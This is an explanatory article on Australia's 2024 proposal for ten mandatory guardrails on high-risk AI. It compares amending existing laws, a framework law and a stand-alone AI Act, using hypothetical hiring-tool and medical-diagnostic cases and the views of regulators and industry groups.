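# Australia's three options for mandatory AI guardrails: existing laws, a framework law or an AI Act

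## The 2024 proposals paper and the rules it wanted to make binding

In September 2024 the Australian Government proposed ten legal duties, which it called guardrails, for organisations that develop or use high-risk artificial intelligence. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set them out in a consultation paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The department left open whether to impose them by amending existing laws, passing a framework law for those laws to refer to, or passing a new AI Act. The government dropped the guardrails in December 2025.

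Businesses that built or used AI in Australia in 2024 already had to obey general laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, copyright and online safety. Some sectors, such as medical devices, motor vehicles and financial services, also had their own laws. The department argued that these laws had gaps and that few rules applied before a product reached anyone.

### How the proposal came about

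The government first asked the public about AI regulation between 1 June and 4 August 2023. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), published that January, found that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", and the later proposals rest on that finding. Most submitters agreed that voluntary promises from companies were too weak, but they disagreed about the remedy. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups more often wanted new laws or an AI Act. The government promised only to consult further on mandatory guardrails and left open whether to amend existing laws or pass new ones.

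To develop the options, the department set up a temporary AI Expert Group of twelve people, mostly lawyers and computer scientists, including an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. The group first met on 2 February 2024 and had until 30 June, according to the minister's announcement, *New artificial intelligence expert group* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). Its terms of reference, quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), include an intention to create a permanent advisory body. When the proposals came out, the department said it had developed the guardrails in consultation with the group (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

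The public then had four weeks, from 5 September to 4 October 2024, to answer sixteen questions. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received over 300 submissions, according to its *Published responses*. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reported that the government had published 275 of them by 17 October. The published set is not quite complete because some submitters withheld permission and the department had technical trouble during the consultation.

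On the same day as the proposals, the government issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which gave firms practical guidance they could follow immediately and was consistent with the guardrails. In a press release carried by Scimex (2024), the government said the standard would give businesses certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails", although the mandatory guardrails were still out for comment.

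### Which AI counts as high-risk

The guardrails would apply to two categories of AI. One covers systems whose uses the organisation intends or can foresee. For this category, the department proposed six principles instead of a fixed list. Under the first five, an organisation would consider the risk of harm to a person's human rights; their physical or mental health or safety; their legal position, including defamation and "similarly significant effects"; groups of people and the collective rights of cultural groups; and the Australian economy, society, environment and rule of law. Under the sixth, it would consider how severe and extensive those harms would be.

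Nearly any software that deals with people carries some risk under the first five principles, so whether a system counts as high-risk probably depends mostly on the sixth, which covers how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how many people it would affect.

The department's employment examples show how this would work. An automated CV-scanning service that determines whether someone is suitable for a job "would be considered" high-risk, because it can shut a person out of work and discriminate against groups. An automated rostering system "could be" high-risk, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties. Software that evaluates workers to make consequential decisions about their jobs "may" be high-risk. A program that pre-fills payroll forms from attendance records is unlikely to qualify.

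The European Union and Canada had both chosen lists of high-risk uses, though Canada's law was still a bill. The department worried that a list would cover harmless uses within a risky field. Principles provide less certainty, since each organisation has to classify its own system and may misclassify it, either by mistake or because it is convenient. The department asked respondents whether they preferred principles or a list. It also pointed out that the answer depends partly on the legal route, because a stand-alone Act or a framework law could contain a binding list, whereas under existing laws the same list might only inform government guidance.

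The other category is general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning models that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes. GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, is the standard example. Nobody can foresee every use of such a model, so a test based on foreseeable uses will miss some of the danger, and by the time a particular harm is foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it. The department therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models.

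The department had not firmly decided to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models. It asked respondents whether it should, and suggested alternatives, including a threshold of computing power (10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations) and advice from a scientific panel. Elsewhere in the paper, it described the category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models. But the definition is based on versatility and has no test of power, so it would cover small, weak models too.

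### The ten guardrails

In shortened form, an organisation that develops or deploys high-risk AI would have to:

1. Publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a strategy for compliance.
2. Run a risk management process.
3. Secure the system and manage the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test the model before release and monitor the system afterwards.
5. Make sure a human can oversee the system and step in.
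6. Tell end-users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content.
7. Give affected people a way to challenge the system's use or outcomes.
8. Share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let third parties check compliance.
10. Carry out conformity assessments and certify compliance.

The department divided this work between developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications, and deployers, who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. One company can be both. The department wanted to give each task to whoever has the information and control to do it. Only the developer knows much about the training data, for example, so the developer would test the model and document where the data came from. The deployer deals with the people affected, so it would tell them about the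 AI and handle their complaints. Developers of GPAI models would also have to attack their own models in testing to look for dangerous capabilities, and anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the government.

The department had not settled the line between developers and deployers. A business that retrains an openly released model has some of a developer's control, and the department asked how much a deployer should be able to change a model before the law treats it as a developer.

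Guardrail 10, which requires conformity assessments, matters most for the choice of law. An assessment checks that a high-risk system and the organisation behind it meet the other guardrails before the system goes on the market. The assessor works from the records kept under Guardrail 9 and the accountability process under Guardrail 1. If the system passes, the organisation gets a certificate it can show the public. The organisation must repeat the assessment periodically, and do a new one if someone retrains the system or changes it in a way that significantly affects compliance.

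The department had not decided whether the assessors would be developers themselves, third parties, or government bodies or regulators. It acknowledged that the supply of qualified assessors might require a different choice in the short term than in the long term. The choice matters because self-certification gives the public much weaker assurance than independent assessment, which costs more and takes longer.

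The assessment is a pre-market obligation, meaning it must be done before the system is sold or used, whoever does it. A law that only provides compensation or penalties after harm cannot impose this kind of obligation. Someone must have the power to act against a developer for releasing an unassessed system, even if it has hurt nobody yet. Testing before release, under Guardrail 4, needs the same sort of power. Australia's therapeutic goods regime, which covers medicines and medical devices, already works like this, but many of the other laws that apply to AI do not.

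### What the department found wrong with current law

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had three main complaints about existing laws. Many put duties on the business that uses an AI model but not on the company that made it, even where the fault lies in the training. Regulators mostly step in after harm has occurred, which works poorly for AI because one faulty system can quickly affect people across several sectors. Penalties and thresholds for action also vary between regimes, so a company working in several sectors faces several sets of rules, sometimes without knowing which regulator is in charge.

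A person who suspects that software treated them unfairly also has to prove it, and even specialists struggle to trace how the most advanced models work. Existing rights can be of little use without that proof. Several guardrails, especially the one on record-keeping, would help people use those rights.

The department's own case study shows that existing law can sometimes do better. The Online Safety Act 2021 lets industry bodies write codes about illegal and restricted online material. The eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, can register a code or, if it falls short, write an industry standard. A code in force since March 2024 requires search engines to take appropriate steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-enabled search results. A standard registered in June 2024 puts duties further up the supply chain, on platforms that distribute open-source machine learning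 models. These rules are preventative, but they cover only particular kinds of online content, so the Commissioner could not have used them against an unfair hiring tool.

The paper's general account of gaps in existing law is believable, and the 2023 submissions support it, but the detailed evidence is weaker. The department did not go through the statute book law by law to show which regimes lacked which powers. Several of the paper's most striking cases of harm, such as a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match and a biased exam-grading algorithm, came from the United States and Britain. The government had just put $4.2 million in the 2024–25 Budget towards clarifying and strengthening existing laws, with reviews of health, consumer and copyright law, but it proposed mandatory guardrails before that work was done and without a full list of the gaps.

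### Three routes and where they differ

Option 1, the domain-specific approach, would add the guardrails to existing laws, one regulatory regime at a time. Option 2, the framework approach, would put the definition of high-risk AI and the guardrails into a single law, which would bind only where other laws refer to it. Option 3, the whole-of-economy approach, would create an AI Act with duties enforceable without relying on other laws, and a regulator to oversee them.

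Four practical questions separate them. The answers below follow the analysis by the department.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the definitions sit? | In each amended law, with a risk that they diverge | In the framework law | In the AI Act |
| Who enforces? | Existing regulators, with existing powers | Existing regulators, with existing powers and penalties | An AI regulator (new, or an existing one with wider powers), alongside existing regulators |
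| Does the law reach developers? | Only where the existing law can | Only where the existing law can | Yes |
| Are pre-market obligations possible? | Only in regimes that already allow them | Limited by the scope and powers of the amended laws | Yes, for high-risk AI across the economy |

Options 1 and 2 are nearly the same on three of the four rows. A framework law would set common terms and model duties, but would depend on existing laws to enforce them.

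Separate work to strengthen and clarify existing laws was to go ahead whichever option the government chose. It included the reviews of health, consumer and copyright law, reform of the Privacy Act, and a legal framework for automated decisions by government. Option 1 also works through existing laws, but it would insert the ten guardrails into them, while the separate work would update the laws or clarify how they apply to AI, regardless of whether the guardrails were adopted. Under all three options, companies would keep all their existing obligations.

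### Two cases for comparison

Two hypothetical cases make the differences easier to see. They are invented for this comparison, though both borrow from examples the department used.

The first is a CV-screening tool. An overseas company (the developer) trains it on past hiring records and sells online access to Australian employers (the deployers), who use it to decide which applicants are suitable. Determining suitability is the one employment use that the department firmly placed in the high-risk category. A program that only sorted applications by date for a human reader would not fit that description. Suppose the hiring records favoured men and the tool now does too. The employer is subject to anti-discrimination law but cannot inspect the training data. The developer can inspect the data but is abroad and has no dealings with the applicants, who may not know that software rejected them.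 Under the guardrails, the developer would have to test the tool and complete a conformity assessment before deployment, and the employers would have to tell applicants about the tool and hear their complaints. The department identified no existing pre-market regime for recruitment software.

The other case is diagnostic software that reads scans for signs of cancer. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the national regulator of medicines and medical devices, already regulates it as a medical device. Faults in such devices can do serious harm. The department cited an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then went undertreated. But the maker of the diagnostic software must already meet safety obligations before sale and answer to a specialist regulator. In guidance from September 2023, the TGA also stressed that developers of medical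 software that may include large language models should be able to show the sources and quality of their training text and its suitability for Australian populations. New AI rules might still help patients, perhaps by requiring clearer notice that AI was involved, but they might also make the developer prove the same thing to two regulators.

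## Option 1: adding the guardrails to existing laws

Under Option 1, agencies would write the guardrails into therapeutic goods law, consumer law, privacy law and any other regime that lacked them, without creating a separate AI law. The regulators who already enforce those laws would enforce the additions. Option 1 would have made the guardrails binding, unlike the government's December 2025 decision to rely on existing laws. People often wrongly describe that decision as a choice of Option 1.

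### How the amendments would happen

Each government agency would compare the laws it administers with the ten guardrails, work out which guardrails were missing, and seek amendments to add them. Regulators could then publish guidance on how the new duties applied to the businesses they oversee. Guidance is not binding, so an agency that only published guidance would not make a guardrail mandatory.

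Ten agencies doing this separately could easily produce ten definitions of high-risk AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources therefore said that Option 1 would need strong central coordination and a clear statement of the government's expectations. It also suggested using the existing drafting directions of the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, and an Attorney-General's Department guide to framing offences and enforcement powers. These would help keep the wording consistent, but they would not make a reluctant agency start work.

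The department also recognised that some regulators might delay AI reform because they had other priorities, too little money or too few technical staff. If each law needed its own bill, the process could take longer than passing one new Act. Businesses might also have to respond to several consultations at once, which is hardest on small firms.

The regulators for competition and consumer protection, media, privacy and online safety already work together in the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), which made a joint submission on the three options (DP-REG, 2024). But the TGA and the workplace regulators are not members, so someone else would have to coordinate them with the other regulators.

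### The online safety example and the British model

The eSafety Commissioner had already done something close to Option 1 for generative AI. When the search industry drafted its code under the Online Safety Act, the Commissioner asked it to take account of recent advances in generative AI. The industry made the changes, and the Commissioner registered the code in September 2023. Search companies must now improve how they deal with AI-generated terrorist and child abuse material and, where relevant, make clear to users when they are using an AI feature.

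The June 2024 industry standard covers "designated internet services", a catch-all for websites and apps outside the other parts of the scheme. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, its measures include risk assessments, enforced policies, ways for users to report problems, transparency reports, and efforts to filter illegal material out of prompts and outputs. The Commissioner introduced these measures without a new Act, and several closely resemble the guardrails on risk management, informing users and handling complaints.

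That was possible because Parliament had already given the Commissioner power to register or write binding rules for a broad class of online services. An agency that can only penalise harm after it occurs would first need new powers from Parliament. Even with that power, the search code did not take effect until more than two years after the Act commenced in January 2022. The example is good evidence that a regulator can adapt an existing regime to AI, but weaker evidence that most regulators could.

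The department compared Option 1 with the approach of Britain's Sunak government. Its March 2023 white paper set out five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Existing regulators would interpret the principles in their own fields, with guidance and extra resources. The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* notes that the British government's February 2024 response still emphasised voluntary measures for developers.

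Option 1 would have gone further than Britain's approach by putting specific duties into law. Before Australia asked the public about Option 1, Britain had already started to look beyond its existing regulators, at least for the most capable models. In the same February 2024 response, the British government said it was considering binding requirements for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. The Starmer government, elected that July, announced that it would legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025.

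### A medical device and a hiring tool

Option 1 would be easy to apply to the diagnostic software that reads scans for signs of cancer. The TGA already controls whether the software can go on sale, so a guardrail that requires testing or assessment before sale could be added to the existing approval rules. The health department had Budget money to look for gaps in health legislation. It might find, for instance, that the device rules covered safety testing well but did not require anyone to tell patients that AI was involved, and it could then add that one duty. The maker would still deal with a single regulator under laws it knew.

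The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that Option 1 limits duplication for businesses like this one, which operate in a single sector. It also saw an advantage in letting agencies learn as they went. For example, if the new notices confused patients, the TGA could revise them before another regulator copied them.

As a specialist regulator, the TGA is also better placed than a general AI regulator would be, at least at first, to judge what diagnostic software should be compared with. The Productivity Commission, in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), argued that a diagnostic tool should be compared with a health practitioner working without it, not with perfect diagnosis. In a rural clinic with a shortage of skilled staff, an imperfect tool may still reduce the risk to patients.

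The CV-screening tool is much harder. Several bodies of law are relevant to it, but none clearly covers the whole problem. The employers' organisation Ai Group, in its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024), lists some of the law that already governs work in Australia. This includes federal, state and territory legislation on industrial relations, discrimination, work health and safety, and workplace surveillance, as well as awards, enterprise agreements and the common law. Ai Group used the list to argue for care in adding more rules, but it also shows that agencies might have to review many statutes for one hiring tool.

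If they did the review well, they could require employers to tell applicants about the software and to set up a complaints process. But a law that covers only employers would place no duties on the overseas developer, the only party that could have found the bias before release.

Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told a parliamentary inquiry that discrimination law already covers new technology and that its general principles do not change. She advised adapting existing laws where appropriate, then regulating specifically for any gaps that AI had created. She was right that an employer cannot escape discrimination law by using software to screen applicants. But the law helps applicants only after they have been rejected, and it does not require anyone to test the software first.

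The department assumed that under Option 1 agencies could add pre-market duties only in regimes that already allowed them. That is a fair description of the option, but Parliament is not limited in this way. It could widen a discrimination Act to make foreign software companies test their products before selling them to Australian employers. This would create a new pre-market regime inside an old statute, run by a regulator used to handling complaints. The department accepted that pre-market guardrails across the economy might also need parts of Option 2 or Option 3.

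In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), ASIC, the corporate and financial services regulator, thought that Options 1 and 2 would make it clearer which regulator was responsible for what, with little overlap. It also recognised that Option 3 might regulate the AI supply chain more efficiently, although it expected complications for regulators, organisations and consumers. The first point applies to the diagnostic software, which benefits from clear responsibility, and the second applies to the hiring tool, which has a supply-chain problem.

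Developers that sell to many sectors would also miss much of the benefit that single-sector firms get. If the company behind the hiring tool sold a similar product to lenders and insurers, it could face different definitions, paperwork and regulators for nearly the same software. The department expected Option 1 to increase the compliance burden on such developers.

### What the Productivity Commission and business groups wanted

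The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic research and advisory body, ruled out Option 3. It saw advantages in Option 1 and would consider Option 2 if a framework law proved more consistent and easier to amend. It doubted that common definitions would help as much as the department hoped, because most businesses that use AI already have to follow several sets of rules.

The Productivity Commission's main objection to an AI Act was legal uncertainty. Courts would have to interpret the new Act, and a ruling in a competition case might not carry over easily to health care or consumer protection. Courts have already tested the existing laws, so businesses have a better idea of what those laws require. The Commission also wanted the law to focus on harmful conduct, whatever technology was used. On this view, an employer who discriminates using software should face the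 same standard as one who discriminates without it.

The point about untested law is a good one, but it also counts against Option 1. A guardrail requiring conformity assessments would be new law whether Parliament put it in an AI Act or an existing statute. If Parliament added a different version to each of ten statutes, the courts would have to interpret ten new provisions.

In response to the concern that regulators would not get round to AI, the Commission said that the government controls their priorities and resources, so it should fund them properly before introducing new legislation. That is true, but it makes Option 1 depend on adequate funding for many regulators at once.

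More important for what happened later was the test the Commission wanted the government to apply before it regulated at all:

1. Check whether existing laws and regulators already deal with the risk. If they do, without unduly constraining AI use or clashing with international approaches, stop there.
2. If they do not, see whether clarifying or amending existing laws would close the gap, and give regulators the money and training to enforce them.
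3. Only if that fails, consider new regulation, and adopt it only where its benefits exceed its costs.

The test can end at the first step, before any guardrail is added to a law. Option 1 assumes that the ten guardrails should be mandatory and concerns where to put them. The Productivity Commission had not accepted that they should be mandatory. For general-purpose models, it preferred to wait and deal with real risks as they emerged, because it thought rules based on speculative harms would be too broad. It viewed Option 1 favourably as a way to introduce guardrails, but was much less committed to the guardrails themselves.

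Business groups were divided over the options. The Australian Information Industry Association, whose members range from start-ups to multinational technology companies, preferred a narrow version of Option 2 in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024). It wanted a framework of principles, with the detail left to technical standards. It rejected Option 3 as heavy-handed and warned against expanding Option 2 until it effectively became Option 3. Yet it also asked for "an effective regulatory body or mechanism" to balance innovation with consumer safety, which goes further than leaving everything to existing regulators.

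Ai Group recommended a blend of Options 1 and 2. It thought a framework would bring some consistency, but that workplace relations needed separate treatment to avoid unintended consequences. It also disliked long-term monitoring duties, which would tie a developer and its customer together for longer than a normal sale. The developer of the hiring tool would have this problem, though it is hard to see how anyone could catch bias that appears after release if the developer and customer had no further contact.

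The Tech Council of Australia represents technology companies such as Atlassian and Canva. Its *TCA Summary*, a September 2024 briefing for members, supported options that used the expertise of established and well-coordinated regulators, a description that fits both Option 1 and Option 2. Its submission more firmly opposed an overarching AI Act or a single AI regulator, as quoted by Swan (2024) in *Time-Consuming and Costly*, an article in The Sydney Morning Herald. The council argued that a new regulator would concentrate expertise and discourage the rest of government from building its own. The Tech Council of Australia had taken a similar position before a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry, proposing targeted reform of genuine gaps and an expert body to advise and coordinate regulators, as in Britain.

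In *Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Australian Financial Review, Cain (2024) reported that the Business Council of Australia, which speaks for large companies, wanted regulators to use a light touch and rely on existing rules as far as possible. The council has not rejected binding rules outright. When an ABC interviewer asked its chief executive, Bran Black, whether he welcomed legislated mandatory AI standards, he said it depended on their content (Business Council of Australia, *Chief Executive Bran Black interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*).

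The Productivity Commission, the Australian Information Industry Association, the Tech Council and the Business Council all opposed a stand-alone Act but agreed on little else. None of them simply asked for all ten guardrails to be added to existing laws.

### The 2025 advice to pause

In 2025 the Productivity Commission applied its test to the guardrails and advised the government to pause them until it had reviewed the gaps in current law. This was reasonable, because without that review nobody could say how much of each guardrail a given statute already contained.

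In the Business Council of Australia's *Productivity Commission provides the right middle ground on AI regulation*, Black called using existing laws a sensible middle ground and said nearly 30 industry groups backed the approach. He accused the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the national union body, of "trying to cut off Australia from global technology change".

Calling a pause a "middle ground" is generous, because all three options in the 2024 consultation ended with mandatory guardrails, while a pause left developers with no new duties in the meantime. Waiting for every gap to appear is also difficult in practice. Reviewers can read a discrimination statute and see that it does not mention software developers, but they may learn little about how often hiring tools discriminate if no law requires developers to test them or keep records.

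### Why the National AI Plan was not Option 1

The government published its National AI Plan in December 2025 and did not proceed with the guardrails. It argued that Australia already had strong laws, most of them not tied to any particular technology, and that regulators could apply them to AI in their own fields. It also planned to set up an AI Safety Institute to study advanced AI and its risks. The government chose this approach partly because it wanted investment and wider use of AI. In *National AI Plan an important step forward*, the Business Council of Australia welcomed the plan as recognition that AI was an economic opportunity, and praised the decision to use existing laws instead of a stand-alone Act.

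Option 1 would have required agencies to find which guardrails were missing from existing laws and add them. The developer of the diagnostic software, for example, might have had to tell hospitals more about its training data, and employers using the hiring tool might have had to tell applicants about it. Under the plan, the government no longer required agencies to add any of the ten guardrails. People call the plan Option 1 because both rely on existing laws and regulators, and neither involves an AI Act.

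The plan is closer to what the 2024 paper said would probably happen if the government adopted none of the three options. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected regulators to go on updating their own rules, but said that without coordinated action the gaps it had found in current law would remain. The plan added to that baseline, notably with the AI Safety Institute, but it did not put the guardrails into law, although the department had said current law was inadequate.

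Supporters of mandatory rules could therefore quote the government in objecting to the plan. The Australian Human Rights Commission had already told the 2024 consultation that Australia urgently needed mandatory guardrails to reduce the human rights risks of AI, and the union for journalists and artists had wanted clear and enforceable protections, as Swan reported. The plan, based on existing laws, gave them neither the guardrails nor a deadline for agencies to close the gaps.

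A defender of the plan could fairly object that the department never proved in its 2024 paper that the gaps were large enough to justify ten new duties across the economy. This objection supports careful review and perhaps fewer guardrails, but it does not show that existing laws are sufficient. The hiring tool is a fairly ordinary example of a product those laws may not reach in time.

The government kept changing existing laws. In July 2026 it listed consumer safety priorities that included changes to privacy, workplace and consumer law, and a digital duty of care that would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. These measures are closer to Option 1 than the plan was, because they would add new duties to particular statutes. But they deal with separate problems on separate timetables, and the government did not present them as a way to bring back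 the ten guardrails. Its binding AI duties of November 2026 apply only to frontier AI companies.

The workplace changes are likely to be contentious. Black called for "workplace settings that deliver balance, not union demands" in *Over-regulation would strangle Australia's AI ambitions*.

Privacy law offers a more concrete example of what an amendment can do. In late 2024 Parliament amended the Privacy Act so that, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The Business Council of Australia supports the aim in its *Submission to the OAIC Consultation on Guidance for Transparency in Automated Decision-Making*, but asks the privacy regulator for clear and practical guidance, which it says will determine how the duty works. A job applicant might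 then learn from an employer's privacy policy that software helps to screen CVs. The duty overlaps with Guardrail 6, on informing people about AI-enabled decisions, but it does not require the software's developer to test the product for bias before selling it.

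## Option 2: a framework law applied through amendments to other laws

Option 2 would put the definition of high-risk AI and the ten guardrails into one new law, but nobody would have to follow the guardrails until another law referred to them. For instance, privacy law might refer to the guardrail on informing people about AI, and therapeutic goods law might refer to the one on testing. A business not covered by any such law would have no duties under the guardrails, even if its AI was high-risk.

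### How a guardrail would become binding

Parliament would first pass the framework law, containing the guardrails and either the six principles for identifying high-risk AI or a list of high-risk uses. Agencies would then seek amendments to make the laws they administer refer to the new provisions. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources called this "activating" the provisions. Each amended law's existing regulator would then enforce the guardrails, using the penalties already in that law.

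The reference could be in an Act of Parliament or in subordinate law (regulations and similar rules that ministers and agencies make under an Act). Either would bind businesses, unlike a reference in a regulator's guidance. If the privacy regulator's guidance recommended testing an AI system before release, a company that skipped the test would not have breached the guardrail. It might have breached an existing duty, such as keeping personal information accurate, but the regulator would have to prove that separately.

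The department expected agencies to treat the framework as best practice and build it into their own laws unless they had "compelling policy reasons" to tailor it or take a different approach. This is firmer than Option 1, under which each agency would start from its own law and wording. But it is still only an expectation, and the department did not say who would judge whether a reason was compelling or what would happen if an agency never made the amendments.

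### The Regulatory Powers Act as a model

The department's example of a framework law was an existing Australian one, the *Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014*. The Act sets out standard powers for federal regulators, covering monitoring, investigation, civil penalties, infringement notices, court-enforceable undertakings and injunctions. Under section 3, the Act "must be triggered by another Act" before a regulator can use these powers.

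Suppose an Act requires laboratories to keep certain records. Under section 8 of the 2014 Act, inspectors can monitor compliance with that requirement only if an Act makes it "subject to monitoring". An Act must also identify the inspectors, the judicial officers who can issue warrants and the courts that deal with disputes. An inspector can then enter a laboratory with the occupier's consent or a warrant, search it, test things found there and copy documents. These monitoring powers have been on the statute book since October 2014, but inspectors can't use them unless an Act triggers them.

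The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting Direction No. 3.5A* (2021) explains how drafters do this. They can trigger one set of powers without the others, so an agency might get investigation powers but not injunctions. They have model clauses to copy, and clauses for common additions such as taking samples. If the change gives an agency more power, the agency has to justify this in the explanatory memorandum, the document that accompanies a bill. The standard set does not suit some regulators, such as ASIC, which has investigation powers designed for its own field.

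This is decent evidence that the technique works in Australian law. The Attorney-General's Department, in *Regulatory powers*, describes the standard provisions as an accepted baseline. But the 2014 Act does almost the reverse of what Option 2 would do. In the laboratory example, another law creates the duty and the 2014 Act supplies the power to enforce it, whereas Option 2's framework law would create the duty and rely on the other law for the power. A weak regulator therefore becomes stronger when Parliament triggers the 2014 Act for it, but Option 2 would give that regulator more duties to enforce without strengthening its powers.

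Parliament could deal with this by linking a law to both frameworks, taking the guardrails from one and, for example, monitoring powers and civil penalties from the other. That would go further than the option in the consultation paper, which relied on existing penalties. But it would not be unusual, since the Office of Parliamentary Counsel already tells drafters to use the 2014 Act instead of writing new enforcement schemes.

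The two also differ in how much say Parliament gets. An earlier bill for the 2014 Act would have let ministers trigger the powers by regulation. The Labor MP Mark Dreyfus told the House of Representatives that a Senate committee had objected because it wanted full parliamentary oversight, and the final version requires an Act. Option 2 would allow references in subordinate law as well. That would be quicker, but it would let an agency impose something as expensive as a conformity assessment on an industry without a new Act.

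### Common definitions and the gaps they leave

The department's case for Option 2 was mostly about consistency. An organisation that builds a general-purpose model may come under several regulators, and with a framework law those regulators would at least use the same terms. The government could maintain the terms in one place and align them with those used in other countries, which would help Australian companies join international AI supply chains. The department also thought a framework law would send a stronger signal of what the government expected. Like Option 1, it would keep the laws and regulators that businesses already know.

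Consistency would depend on how often agencies tailored the wording. A flaw in the shared definition would affect every law that referred to it, whereas under Option 1 it might affect only one statute. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, complained that the department had not clearly separated general-purpose AI from narrow AI, which does one defined task. It gave the example of a simple statistical model that classifies flowers. If redesigning the model to classify trees counts as adapting it for another purpose, the flower model meets the definition of general-purpose AI.

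The department's account of gaps between regulatory regimes is harder to follow. It listed coverage of possible gaps as a benefit of Option 2, so that companies could not exploit loopholes, but wrote under limitations that the option "retains gaps across regimes".

A framework law would close some gaps but leave others. Suppose credit law and insurance law both cover a company but define high-risk AI differently. The company could describe its product in whichever way attracts fewer duties, and a common definition would make that harder. A framework law would also help where a regulator has authority over a company but its law has no suitable AI duty. It would do nothing about companies that none of the amended laws covers, including many AI developers. The department acknowledged that duties might not apply to developers, so its claim that a framework law would cover gaps is too broad.

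As with Option 1, Parliament could widen an existing law to cover developers. It would have to do this separately for each law, and the framework law would add little beyond the wording of the duties.

Timing is also a problem, because many agencies would have to agree to change their laws at about the same time. The department suggested choosing the first laws to amend while the framework law was still being developed. Otherwise, Parliament could pass a complete set of guardrails that would not bind anyone for years.

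### The two cases under Option 2

For the diagnostic software, Option 2 would be much like Option 1. Parliament would amend therapeutic goods law to refer to the guardrails, and the TGA would enforce them together with its existing rules. The health department would start from the framework's wording and need a good reason to change it. It would probably have one for Guardrail 10, because a separate conformity assessment could repeat the TGA's own checks.

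Common definitions would help more with the CV-screening tool, because several areas of law affect it. Workplace, discrimination and privacy law could all refer to the same guardrails, so an employer would not have to work out three meanings of high-risk AI. But the overseas developer would have to test for bias before release only if one of those laws applied to it. Privacy law might be the best way to regulate the developer, if it stores applicants' CVs and the Privacy Act covers it. Even then, a duty to test hiring software would fit awkwardly in a law about handling personal information.

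Employers might try to get the same result by contract, refusing to buy the tool unless the developer tests it. AusPayNet (2024), the payments industry's association and self-regulatory body, doubted that this would always work, because many Australian firms, particularly smaller ones, rely on large global technology companies and may lack the bargaining power to make them follow the guardrails. If a framework law bound only the employer, a small business would be responsible for a product it couldn't inspect or change.

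The developer might also sell a similar product to lenders, who would use it to score loan applicants. ASIC gave AI credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use because it may discriminate unfairly and exclude people from finance. Lenders with credit licences must already do everything necessary to provide their services efficiently, honestly and fairly, and must have a system for resolving disputes. ASIC could build on those duties. Under option 2, a rejected job applicant would have the same guardrails, but enforcement would depend on the powers of the workplace or discrimination regulator, so the same rules could be enforced better for one product than for the other.

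### What regulators and legal and payments bodies preferred

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy and access to government information, gave the clearest support for Option 2. It thought a framework law would strengthen existing laws without the duplication and confusion that a separate AI regulator might cause. Guardrail 3, for example, involves privacy, copyright and critical infrastructure law, and the OAIC doubted that one AI regulator could work effectively across all three. It also thought people would not know where to complain if there were a separate regulator.

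The OAIC rejected Option 1 partly because it would be limited to current law and the enforcement powers of existing regulators. This is a weak reason to prefer Option 2, because the department described it as having the same limit. The OAIC's argument is stronger if its other proposals are also adopted, especially more powers and resources for existing regulators. The OAIC also had an interest in the outcome, as it called itself "in many ways the default regulator of AI" and would keep that role under Option 2.

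ASIC favoured both Options 1 and 2 over an AI Act but leaned towards Option 2, which it considered more likely to produce a consistent baseline and still flexible enough for different industries. However, it conceded that an AI Act with its own regulator would probably close the gaps in coverage and jurisdiction that make supply-chain guardrails hard to enforce. Because ASIC preferred the other options, its concession is fairly strong evidence that these gaps are Option 2's main weakness.

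ASIC raised two practical problems that a framework law would have to address. First, a guardrail can be weaker than the law that refers to it. For example, Guardrail 6 includes a "best efforts" standard, but financial services law already prohibits false or misleading representations, and ASIC did not want the guardrail to weaken that prohibition. Second, conformity assessments could involve a lot of work, and ASIC questioned whether it would be efficient for regulators to carry them out themselves. When it reviewed 23 financial firms, it gathered information on more than 600 AI and advanced data analytics models that they were using or developing in December 2023.

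The Reserve Bank of Australia said it did not prefer any of the three options. It asked for more detail on how each would work and affect existing regulation and industry practice.

The Law Council of Australia, the national body for the legal profession, was more cautious about an AI Act than about the guardrails. According to its *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024), a summary of its submission, mandatory guardrails across the supply chain could be effective, "rather than a comprehensive AI-specific Act at this early stage". The summary does not endorse Option 1 or Option 2 by name. The Law Council's position is also hard to match to either, because guardrails across the whole supply chain would have to bind developers, which those two options would often fail to do.

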